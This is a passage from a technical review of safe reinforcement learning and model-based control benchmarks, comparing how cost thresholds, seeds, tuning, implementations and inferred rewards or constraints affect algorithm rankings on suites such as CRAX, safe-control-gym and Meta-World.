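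GUARD, released by Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, adds tasks such as chasing moving targets. Its hazards can move or float in the air, so drones and robot arms must sense and avoid them in three dimensions. DSRL, also from 2023, is a collection of datasets for learners that train on recorded data without acting in the environment. The datasets contain observations, actions, rewards and costs from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and a driving simulator. Some learners trained this way stay safe even with wrong rewards.

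The newest suite is CRAX, from June 2026. It has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty.

| Task and robot | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (Point) | Approaching and reaching goals | Touching or entering hazards | 12 hazards become 20 |
| Circle (Point) | Circling fast at a set radius | Leaving the permitted area, entering hazards | The area shrinks and two hazards appear |
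| Push (Point) | Pushing a block to a goal | Touching or entering hazards | The goal starts to move |
| Velocity (Humanoid) | Moving forward | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit halves |
| Height (Humanoid) | Moving forward | Rising above a height limit | The limit falls from 1.30 m to 1.00 m |
| Lift (six-legged Spider) | Walking forward | Touching the floor with restricted feet | Two restricted feet become four |
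| Pathway (two-legged Walker2d) | Walking forward | Stepping into hazard zones, falling | The longest gap between hazards falls from 6 m to 2 m |
| Reach (two-link arm) | Getting close to a target | Moving any part of the arm over a hazard | 4 hazards become 10 |

By default, the learner observes the robot's joint positions and velocities, plus lidar and compass readings in navigation tasks. It can also learn from camera images.

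### How the algorithms handle cost

Most algorithms in these comparisons extend PPO (proximal policy optimization) or its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Both improve a policy in small steps, because data collected with the current policy give poor estimates of how a very different policy would perform. The unmodified versions ignore cost, so researchers use them to see what an unconstrained agent does.

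The simplest modification subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. With $J_r$ for the expected return, $J_c$ for the expected cost and $d$ for the threshold, they solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. With a threshold of 25, an average cost of 35 increases the penalty for unsafe behavior in the next update, and an average cost of 15 reduces it. The weight reacts late, so the cost tends to swing around the threshold. PPO-PID dampens these swings by adding two terms to the weight, one for the current gap between cost and threshold and one for how fast the cost is changing.

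Constrained policy optimization (CPO) applies the cost limit directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a weight. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that are close to the current one and satisfy the limit. If there is none, it reduces cost and ignores reward. FOCOPS solves almost the same problem with simpler computations. P3O gradually raises a penalty while the policy violates the constraint. CRPO improves reward when the cost is within the threshold and reduces cost when it is not.

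PPO-Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations, so an agent that has used 20 of its 25 units can behave more carefully than one that has used none. The agent receives a penalty once the budget runs out.

### Results in CRAX

The standard experiments in *CRAX* train each algorithm for 500 million steps on every task and level. Each experiment consists of ten training runs that differ only in their random seed. The final policies run for 128 evaluation episodes, and an algorithm counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25. The safe algorithm with the highest reward wins the task. The last column of the table re-scores the same policies with a cost limit of 27.

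| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Safe at a limit of 25 | Safe at a limit of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 25% |

No algorithm is best at everything. PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliably safe, but it often earns little reward. The fixed penalty was safe on 88% of tasks at level 1 but only 25% at level 3, which supports Ray and colleagues' objection that nobody can choose the right penalty in advance.

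The cost limit of 25 has a large effect on this table. Several algorithms steer toward exactly that cost, so their results fall just above or just below it. CRPO counts as unsafe in 10 of 24 cases, but in 7 of them its cost was between 25.0 and 26.3. On the Reach task at level 3, it earned 140.0 at a cost of 25.0 and lost to FOCOPS, which earned 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. At a limit of 27, CRPO would have five wins instead of three. Algorithms with costs far above 25, such as PPO-Sauté, are unsafe at either limit.

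An algorithm can win on a task while barely performing it. On level 3 of Spider Lift, where the robot must keep four of its six feet off the floor, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. The safe algorithms had essentially learned to stand still. Ray and colleagues had the same problem in 2019 with the four-legged Doggo, on which PPO-Lagrangian kept its costs low but earned 0% of PPO's reward.

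Learning from camera images is much harder than learning from the usual sensor readings. The agents received 64 by 64 pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four algorithms tested, including unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful from images, even at level 1. On Goal, Push and Circle, every algorithm earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with sensor readings, and still less with the outside camera. The constrained algorithms also had more trouble keeping to the cost limit. On the five failed tasks, the algorithms had trouble learning to move from images at all, so those results don't measure safety.

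### What an average cost can hide

Policies that behave very differently can all have an average cost below 25. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 480 in the remaining 5% passes, because its average cost is 24.

| Cost per episode | Average cost | Episodes without any cost | Average cost in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 95% of episodes, 480 in 5% | 24 | 95% | 480 |
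| 24 in every episode | 24 | 0% | 24 |
| 1 in every episode | 1 | 0% | 1 |

If the cost represents wear on a joint, the policies in the first two rows may be equally good. If it represents time spent in contact with a person, the first policy is usually harmless but sometimes terrible. A test of 128 episodes is too short to judge the first policy reliably. It passes if six or fewer episodes are bad, which has a 54% chance of happening.

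Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost threshold makes no sense when any violation is a catastrophe. They set the threshold to zero and measure the safety probability, the share of episodes without any cost. They also report the safe reward, the average return when every episode with a violation is given a return of 0.

The paper that introduces SB-TRPO tests it against ten existing algorithms, including C-TRPO, a variant of CPO. The tests use five seeds and 20 million training steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including the harder version of Goal with the Point robot.

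| Algorithm | Safety probability | Safe reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.3 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 88 |

The first four algorithms would pass the usual threshold of 25, although between 12% and 32% of their episodes contain a violation. The two safest have negative rewards, which means the robot tended to move away from its goals. In videos of a similar task, Car robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO stayed away from the area containing the goals and hazards.

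The older algorithms struggle when the cost threshold is zero. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the weight a Lagrangian method puts on cost can only rise. The policy stays unsafe if the weight rises too slowly and becomes permanently overcautious if it rises too far. CPO finds no nearby policy with zero cost, so it spends many updates reducing cost alone. SB-TRPO instead aims for 75% of the achievable cost reduction in each update and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward.

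SB-TRPO offers a better compromise on most of these tasks, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Wagner and colleagues tuned its main setting but ran the older algorithms with SafePO's default settings, which Ji and colleagues had used with a threshold of 25. On the Hopper speed-limit task, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, with a safety probability of 1.0 and a similar reward. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the Goal and Push tasks.

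Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older algorithms with a threshold of 15. On the Swimmer speed limit, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, because the robot used its allowance in nearly every episode. On Goal, it fell only from 0.86 to 0.69. The same threshold can therefore affect safety very differently depending on the task. The looser threshold sometimes improved task performance. On the Circle task with the Car robot, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.5 to 11, while its safety probability fell from 0.97 to 0.69.

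### What else decides the ranking

#### Threshold and episode length

A threshold of 25 is stricter in a long episode than in a short one. Episodes in CRAX last 200 steps for Reach and 2,000 for Push, Pathway and Velocity. If every unsafe step cost 1, the threshold would allow unsafe behaviour in 12.5% of steps in Reach and 1.25% in the 2,000-step tasks. The tasks also compute cost differently. The cost of exceeding the speed limit is the same however large the excess, while the cost in Pathway rises the deeper a foot lands in a hazard zone. Costs on different tasks are therefore not comparable.

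PPO-Lagrangian lost much more reward when its constraint threshold was tightened from 25 to 15 than it gained when the threshold was loosened from 25 to 35.

#### Tasks with little conflict between reward and cost

In CRAX, even PPO without a constraint stayed below the cost threshold on Humanoid Height at level 1, with a cost of 20.2, and on Walker Pathway at levels 1 and 2, with costs of 15.0 and 21.8. Differences between algorithms on these tasks therefore reflect only how well they learned to walk. Both of PPO's wins in the table come from these tasks.

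PPO's reward can be far below the most that an agent could earn without a constraint, although researchers often treat it as that maximum. On one Push task, Ji and colleagues measured a reward of 0.82 for PPO and 4.35 for RCPO, a Lagrangian method that kept within the cost limit. An unconstrained agent can do everything a constrained one can, so PPO had not learned the task well. The same thing happened in CRAX on Point Goal at level 2, where PPO earned 30.0 and FOCOPS earned 73.3 safely. In such cases, dividing a constrained algorithm's reward by PPO's, as Ray and colleagues and Ji and colleagues do, makes the constrained algorithm look better than it is.

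#### Tuning

Ordinary training settings can matter more than the choice of safety method. PPO's clip setting limits how far one update can change the policy. On Point Push at level 1, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still at the limit. FOCOPS, which does not use the clip, had won the main comparison on this task with a reward of 64.3, and it reached at most 71.2 in a search over its own safety settings. So FOCOPS won partly because the default clip hurt its competitors.

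Costs changed much less than rewards. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, they stayed close to the limit under almost all the settings tested on Point Goal and Point Push. The evidence that these algorithms can keep average cost near a limit is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them by reward.

#### Implementation

Different implementations of the same algorithm can give very different results. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with older ones at a cost threshold of 25. The table shows TRPO-Lagrangian's results on the Humanoid speed-limit task, with reward as a share of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the threshold.

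| Library | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.72 | 2.38 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI's Safety-Starter-Agents | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Depending on the library, the algorithm is capable but unsafe, capable and safe, or safe and useless.

Differences between implementations also affect older conclusions. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found that CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward across Safety Gym but violated the constraint heavily, while the Lagrangian methods came close to satisfying it. This contradicted the paper that had introduced CPO. Ji and colleagues later ran OpenAI's code and SafePO on four navigation tasks. CPO's cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the threshold with OpenAI's code and 1.1 to 1.8 times with SafePO, so the code accounts for part of CPO's reputation for violating constraints.

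The choice of simulator affects scores less when the task definitions match. On the Ant speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000 at a cost of about 25 in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, although it needed about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Scores on the navigation tasks are not comparable between the two suites, because the CRAX versions have more goals and denser hazards.

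#### Cost during training

Final scores don't show how an agent behaved during training. On Humanoid Velocity at level 1, *CRAX* tracked four algorithms that all satisfied the limit at the end. Three of them had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned the fastest on average, so a table of final results shows the benefit of its approach but not its violations during training.

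Unsafe steps during training matter only if the agent learns in the real world. Wagner and colleagues assume that agents train in simulation, so they measure only the finished policy. Ray and colleagues introduced the cost rate because they expected more agents to train directly in the real world. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, while the measure in CRAX counts only the cost above the threshold. An agent whose cost stays at 24 per 1,000-step episode throughout training gets a perfect score in CRAX but has a cost rate of 0.024, or about one unsafe step in 42.

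#### The number of seeds

Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different results. The CRAX experiments used 20 seeds for every algorithm on all eight level 1 tasks to determine how many runs a comparison needs. The uncertainty below is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, as a percentage of the average score.

| Seeds | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
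| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Using more than five seeds reduces the uncertainty only a little on most tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where some runs never learn a useful policy.

Using few seeds can also hide the problem. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher who stopped at three would have seen a misleadingly precise result.

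Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment in 2019. They based their main conclusions on averages over 18 environments, which reduces the effect of luck, but a difference of 20% or 30% on a single task with three seeds is weak evidence. Wagner and colleagues used five seeds, which is enough for the large gaps in their results, such as safety probabilities of 0.34 and 0.86, but not for ranking algorithms a few points apart.

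### The case for expected cost

Despite these problems, there are good arguments for expected cost. Many real limits concern totals, such as battery charge or wear, and an occasional high-cost episode is acceptable if the average stays low. Expected cost also has the same mathematical form as expected return, so an algorithm can estimate and reduce it with the methods it already uses for reward. Finally, it reflects severity, whereas under the safety probability an episode with a cost of 1 counts the same as one with a cost of 480. A policy that brushes a hazard once in every episode would therefore have a worse safety probability than one that causes a disaster in one episode out of twenty.

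High safety probabilities are also hard to measure. If a policy completes 128 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, which is far too high for a robot that works among people.

The disagreement is about the threshold. Costs are never negative, so the expected cost can be zero only if violations have zero probability. Wagner and colleagues rely on this when they run the older algorithms with a threshold of zero. With any positive threshold, the expected cost doesn't distinguish many small violations from a few severe ones.

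Ray and colleagues mention two kinds of constraint that would separate these cases. One limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a given amount, and the other limits the average cost of the worst episodes, as in the last column of the example above. Training an agent to satisfy these constraints is harder, but a benchmark could report the share of violation-free episodes and the average cost of the worst 5% without any further training, because calculating the average cost already requires the cost of each evaluation episode.

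## What do the benchmarks measure in model-based control?

The algorithms in the CRAX comparison learn by trial and error which actions bring high reward. A model-based controller instead predicts the results of possible actions and picks those with the best predicted result. It needs a dynamics model, which computes the next state from the current state and action, as well as a reward to maximise and any constraints to satisfy. An engineer can specify each of these, or the controller can learn it from data. A benchmark tests reward or constraint inference only if it withholds the reward or the constraint, and the standard benchmarks for model-based control rarely withhold either.

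### Predict, optimise, act and repeat

Most controllers in these benchmarks use model predictive control (MPC), which repeats the same loop many times per second:

1. The controller measures or estimates the current state.
2. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead over a short horizon.
3. It searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted penalty among those that respect the constraints.
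4. It carries out only the first action or the first few, then starts again from the new state.

With states $x$, actions $u$, dynamics model $f$, penalty $\ell$, constraint $g$ and a horizon of $H$ steps, the search in each round solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\; \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)+\ell_H(x_H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad g(x_i,u_i)\le 0 .$$

Control engineers call $\ell$ a cost, but it is a reward with the sign reversed, not the safety cost of a CMDP. The last term, $\ell_H$, represents the cost of everything that happens after the horizon. Learning systems estimate it with a neural network called a critic. Without a good estimate, a controller that plans half a second ahead will drive into a dead end that takes two seconds to reach.

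A controller that plans by search has to simulate many possible futures within milliseconds, and older physics engines were too slow for this when a robot had many joints and contacts. *MuJoCo* (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012) presents an engine designed for such controllers. The engine describes a robot by its joint angles instead of tracking every body part separately, and computes contact forces without the stiff artificial springs that earlier simulators used.

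In *An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots*, Erez, Lowrey and colleagues used MuJoCo to control a simulated humanoid in a DARPA robotics competition. Their controller planned 500 ms ahead and produced a new plan about every 30 ms. They made contacts in the model softer than real ones because the optimiser works better when forces change smoothly. The resulting errors grow over the planning horizon but matter little if the controller replaces each plan early.

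The competition ran the robot in a different engine, ODE, where feet slipped slightly even when they should have stuck. The team's state estimator assumed that feet don't slip, so the controller kept correcting disturbances that did not exist, and these corrections disturbed the robot. Benchmarks usually avoid this mismatch because the planner and the test use the same engine. If the planner also has the engine's exact settings, its model has no error, and the benchmark tests only the search.

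### safe-control-gym

Controllers that need equations of motion cannot use most safety suites. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that Safety-Gymnasium, for example, provides more than 40 sensor readings but no information about the dynamics. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) called for simulators that serve both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers and make prior knowledge of the dynamics available. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) described a suite built for this purpose.

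The original suite simulates three systems in Bullet: a cart on a rail that must balance a hinged pole (the cart-pole), a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. Later versions add a quadrotor that flies in three dimensions. The controller must either hold a target state or follow a path such as a circle.

At the start of each episode, the suite gives the controller formulas for the dynamics, the penalty and the constraints. For the quadrotor that only moves vertically, the dynamics are

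$$\ddot z = T/m - g,$$

where $\ddot z$ is the upward acceleration, $T$ the thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ gravity. Hovering requires a thrust of $mg$. A controller whose model has a mass 10% too high applies 10% too much thrust, and the quadrotor accelerates upward at about 1 m/s² until feedback corrects it. Researchers can create such errors on purpose by changing masses and lengths. They can also add noise to the motor commands or sensor readings, or push the robot with an outside force.

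The penalty grows with the squared distance from the target and the squared control effort. Reinforcement learning agents can receive the negative of this penalty as their reward. The constraints limit states, such as the pole's angle, or inputs, such as motor thrust, and they apply at every step, not just on average.

#### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared classical controllers, reinforcement learning agents, and methods that combine a given model with learning. One of the combined methods, GP-MPC, starts from the suite's formula for the robot's motion and learns how the actual motion differs from it. It also stays farther from the constraints where its predictions are uncertain.

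On the cart-pole, GP-MPC started with physical parameters that were 150% too high. After learning, it followed almost the same path as a classical controller with the correct parameters. PPO and SAC, another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to perform as well as GP-MPC did before any learning. GP-MPC reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to the model it started with, so the result mostly measures how much it helps to start with a roughly correct formula.

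The methods also differed in how much data they needed to satisfy the constraints. PPO with a safety layer (a learned filter that alters actions likely to break a constraint) eventually had about as few violations as GP-MPC on the cart-pole but needed far more training. Plain PPO's violations fell during training but never got as low as GP-MPC's.

Robustness depended on the type of disturbance. The controllers that used a model performed better when the pole's length changed. An agent called RAP, which trained against an adversary that disturbed its motor commands, handled noise in those commands well but performed less well with a different pole. Passing a test with one type of disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a controller will handle other types.

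These comparisons illustrate what the suite can do, but Yuan and colleagues warn that quantitative conclusions require careful tuning. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues likewise found that reliably comparing classical and learned quadrotor controllers is harder than it looks. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) compares MPC with reinforcement learning after systematic tuning of both. On a simulated chemical reactor, MPC had a penalty of 1,332, compared with averages of 1,346 for PPO and 1,400 for SAC. None of the five PPO runs beat MPC, but PPO's average was only 1% worse.

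#### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use safe-control-gym mainly to test safety filters, which check an agent's action and change it if it would break a constraint. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano et al., 2025) trained PPO on the suite's quadrotor and also flew a real Crazyflie drone. An agent trained without the filter tracked its path poorly once the filter started changing its actions. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the quadrotor to compare filters with constrained reinforcement learning under limits on position and tilt.

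*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the suite ignores, without warning, the starting states that researchers configure for the quadrotors and uses its defaults instead. With these defaults, about a third of episodes for the two-dimensional quadrotor and two thirds for the three-dimensional one start outside the permitted angle. Even a perfect controller would have violations in those episodes if violations at the first step count. The study restored the configured ranges and started every episode well inside the limits.

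The *ControlHarbor* benchmark (2026) tests controllers written by AI coding agents on both the original robot and altered versions. On a simulated humanoid, three of nine sessions produced a controller that covered the required distance and earned at least 90% of the return of a reinforcement learning policy. All three failed when the motors were weaker. When the task explicitly required robustness, two of nine sessions produced walking controllers that passed the full set of tests, while a SAC policy trained with varied physics and pushes did not. But all nine failed a separate test with a 100 N push, which another SAC policy, trained with added noise and delay, passed. Agent-written controllers can therefore rank above or below SAC policies on the same robot and reward, depending on which changes in the dynamics the benchmark includes.

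### Learned models on general task suites

Model-based reinforcement learning applies the same idea when the agent isn't given the equations. The agent records what happens when it acts, fits a dynamics model to the data, and uses the model to plan or to train a policy on simulated experience. Researchers often test such agents on general suites without safety constraints. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron et al., 2018) presents a standard one, with uniform tasks and easily interpretable rewards.

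In many early tests, the planner received the reward formula and learned only the dynamics. Problems found in comparisons by 2019 remain relevant. Some agents stopped improving even with more data because of errors in their dynamics models. Longer planning horizons did not reliably help, and rules that end an episode early, such as when the robot falls, were hard to combine with planning.

Making a dynamics model more accurate on average does not necessarily improve control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes this to training the model for accuracy across all the recorded data, when control depends on accuracy in the states that matter for the task. For example, a model of a car that predicts open-road driving well can still lead to bad control if it is wrong about braking. The paper proposes giving more weight to relevant data during training.

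Most recent agents also learn the reward by fitting a network to the reward values the simulator returns. Their scores still depend heavily on how they search for actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) ran one such agent, TD-MPC2, in three ways on DeepMind Control tasks, using trained models each time.

| How TD-MPC2 chose actions | Average return |
|---|---|
| Its original planner, which samples many action sequences | 657 |
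| Dream-MPC's planner, which improves a plan step by step using gradients | 433 |
| Its learned policy, without planning | 367 |

Changing only the planner raises the score from 433 to 657, so a low score is not necessarily caused by errors in the learned dynamics or reward. The ranking of planners also depends on the agent. With models from another agent, BMPC, the gradient planner outperformed the sampling planner. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a useful control by testing one algorithm, MR.Q, with and without MPC on three groups of tasks.

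### Learned models under constraints

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns the dynamics, reward and cost from camera images. Planning with a learned model is risky because optimisation favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model will overestimate the return of the plan that looks best by 3.2 on average.

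LAMBDA samples several plausible dynamics models. It uses the highest predicted return among them, which encourages exploration, and the highest predicted cost, which encourages caution. On six Safety Gym tasks, it was the only algorithm in the comparison that stayed within the cost limit every time. It trained for 1 to 2 million steps per task, while the older algorithms trained for 10 million, or 100 million for the four-legged robot. It failed to learn to push a box, which As and colleagues attribute to the robot's limited view.

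Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, reduced costs much further. On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, one version of their agent earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at a 94.3% lower cost. Another version plans at every step and scales each plan's predicted cost up to a full episode. With a horizon of 15 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps and a threshold of 25, a single predicted unsafe step becomes a cost of

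$$\frac{1}{15}\times 1000 \approx 67,$$

which is enough to reject the plan. A cost model that wrongly predicts danger therefore makes the agent avoid safe routes, and one that misses danger lets unsafe plans through.

Huang and colleagues also ran a planner that used the true simulator as its model. It still struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles, because it had a short horizon and no critic to estimate costs beyond it. A planner with a perfect model is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on performance.

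*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies this approach to driving, using recorded data. Its dataset contains rewards, costs and a safety signal from a vision-language model.

### Who supplies the reward and the constraint?

| Method | Dynamics | Reward | Constraint or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC in safe-control-gym | Given, sometimes with wrong parameters | Given as a formula | Given as a formula |
| GP-MPC | Given, then corrected from data | Given as a formula | Given as a formula |
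| TD-MPC2 | Learned | Learned from observed values | None |
| LAMBDA and SafeDreamer | Learned | Learned from observed values | Learned from observed values |
| SafeDreamer's comparison planner | True simulator | Supplied by the simulator | Supplied by the simulator |

None of these methods performs reward or constraint inference. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer come closest, because they have to estimate the reward and cost in states they have not visited. But they learn to do this by ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator provides the correct values at every step. A learner that sees only demonstrations or comparisons never receives these values. A high score for SafeDreamer is therefore evidence that it can plan safely when it has observed the cost, but not that it could infer a hidden cost.

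These benchmarks can still test inference if researchers hide the formulas or the observed values and let the agent plan with an inferred reward or constraint. The score then depends on two estimates, both of which can be wrong.

### How the two errors mix

Let $s$ be the state that an action really leads to and $\hat s$ the predicted one, and let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the inferred one. The error in the predicted reward is

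$$\hat r(\hat s)-r(s)=\underbrace{\big[\hat r(\hat s)-r(\hat s)\big]}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\big[r(\hat s)-r(s)\big]}_{\text{dynamics error}} .$$

The planner uses only $\hat r(\hat s)$, the inferred reward at the predicted state, so it cannot distinguish errors in the reward from errors in the dynamics model. These errors also interact, because an inaccurate dynamics model can predict states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the inferred reward is least reliable.

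Constraints have the same problem. Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s towards a line that it must not cross, and its model assumes that the brakes slow it by 4 m/s². The predicted stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 4}=0.50\ \text{m}.$$

The robot keeps a margin of 5 cm, so it starts braking fully 0.55 m before the line. If the true deceleration is 3.6 m/s², it needs 0.556 m and crosses the line by about 0.6 cm, although it knew exactly where the line was. Replanning doesn't help, because the brakes are already fully on. The extra stopping distance grows quickly with speed, and at 4 m/s the same 10% error in deceleration adds 22 cm.

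An error in the inferred constraint can have the same effect. The next table varies both the deceleration and where the learner places the line.

| Deceleration in the model | Inferred position of the line | Where the robot stops | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 5.0 cm before the true line | No |
| Too high | Correct | 0.6 cm past it | Yes |
| Correct | 6 cm too far away | 1.0 cm past it | Yes |
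| Too high | 6 cm too far away | 6.6 cm past it | Yes |
| Too high | 6 cm too close | 5.4 cm before it | No |

The three failures have the same violation rate but different causes. In the last row, the errors in the two estimates cancel out, so the robot appears to have found the constraint. If someone later corrected the dynamics model, the robot would stop earlier than necessary.

### Separating the errors

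Researchers can separate the errors by running the same planner with each combination of true and estimated components.

| Dynamics model | Reward or constraint | Possible causes of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The planner or its horizon |
| True | Inferred | The planner or the inference |
| Learned | True | The planner or the dynamics model |
| Learned | Inferred | Any of these |

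The difference between the runs in the first two rows measures the loss from inference error when the dynamics are right, and the difference between the first and third rows measures the loss from dynamics error. If the losses in the second and third rows don't add up to the loss in the last, the errors amplify or offset each other. Researchers should also record a graded measure such as stopping distance, because a count of violations doesn't show how close the robot came to committing one.

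The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the horizon, the critic and the starting states. Huang and colleagues' planner with the true simulator fails this condition because it lacks the cost critic that some versions of SafeDreamer have. As and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of planners by giving LAMBDA's learned model to an MPC method without critics. The MPC method performed considerably worse than LAMBDA, and since both used the same model, the difference came from how they chose actions.

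The true dynamics must come from the same engine, with the same settings, as the test. Otherwise, the run still contains a model error. Planning with the true dynamics also does not correct an inference that relied on wrong dynamics. If the learner misjudged how well a demonstrator could brake, it may therefore have put the constraint boundary in the wrong place.

Combining learned dynamics with the true reward is harder for agents that learn from images. They plan with internal codes instead of positions and speeds, so a reward formula written for positions doesn't apply to their predictions. Researchers can approximate this combination by training the agent's reward network on true reward values, as LAMBDA and SafeDreamer already do. They can then train a second reward network on the inferred values and compare the two. Both networks should be trained on the same recorded data and used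 with the same frozen dynamics model. Otherwise, agents with different rewards explore different places and learn different dynamics, so the comparison again mixes errors in the reward with errors in the dynamics.

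## What do manipulation suites measure, and what do they leave out?

In safe-control-gym, a controller's penalty can be a formula because distance from a target path is easy to write down. Manipulation is harder to score this way. A program can easily check whether a door is open, but a reward for every useful movement toward opening it is much harder to design. Manipulation suites therefore combine up to three measures: a success check, a dense reward that gives credit for progress at every step, and a cost for unsafe behaviour.

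| Suite | What it scores | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Dense reward and success check | Reward inference from preferences; learning many tasks at once |
| robosuite | Success check, optional dense reward | Reinforcement learning and imitation |
| ManiSkill | Success check, dense reward on many tasks | Reinforcement learning on GPUs and imitation |
| LIBERO | Success check | Policies that follow instructions |
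| RoboCasa, built on robosuite | Success check on kitchen tasks | Policies that follow instructions |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Goal conditions for 1,000 household activities | Long household tasks |
| Safe Isaac Gym, part of Safety-Gymnasium | Reward and cost | Constrained reinforcement learning |
| ReDMan | Reward and cost for robot hands | Constrained reinforcement learning |

Meta-World is the usual choice for testing reward inference because a scripted teacher can use its dense reward to judge which of two behaviors is better. Safe Isaac Gym and ReDMan give the agent the cost signal, so neither tests constraint inference. Most policies tested on LIBERO and RoboCasa are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, without inferring a reward.

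### When return and success disagree

Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Its official score is the average success rate, but agents train on a dense reward. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of that reward, called V1 and V2.

For V1, the designers wrote one reward for picking up and placing an object. It guided the gripper through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close, lift, carry and lower. They removed steps from this sequence to create rewards for other tasks. On some tasks, training on V1 never produced a policy with a high success rate. V1 also depends on the past, because it tracks whether the gripper has already closed. A learned reward that receives only the current state and action therefore cannot always reproduce it, however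 good the evidence.

For V2, the designers wrote a mostly separate reward for each task from conditions such as "the gripper holds the object". Each condition has a value between 0 and 1, and the reward combines the values and multiplies the result by 10. For two conditions with values $a$ and $b$ that must both hold, the reward is

$$r = 10\cdot\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}.$$

Suppose a door task had only two conditions, a grip on the handle and an open door. With a perfect grip ($a=1$) and a nearly open door ($b=0.8$), the robot would earn 8 per step, compared with 10 for a fully open door. In a 250-step episode, one policy might earn 2 per step for 150 steps, open the door, and earn 10 per step for the remaining 100, for a return of 1,300. Another might earn 2 per step for 50 steps and then hold the door nearly open for 200, for a higher return of 1,700 even though it never succeeds.

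Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) reported in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that PPL, their method for learning a policy directly from comparisons, had the highest return on Meta-World's Door-Open task but a relatively low success rate. They attribute this to an imprecise reward that policies can exploit. With one of their four datasets, PPL succeeded in 39.3% of episodes, while P-IQL, which first infers a reward from the comparisons, succeeded in 47.7%. P-IQL also succeeded more often with the other three datasets.

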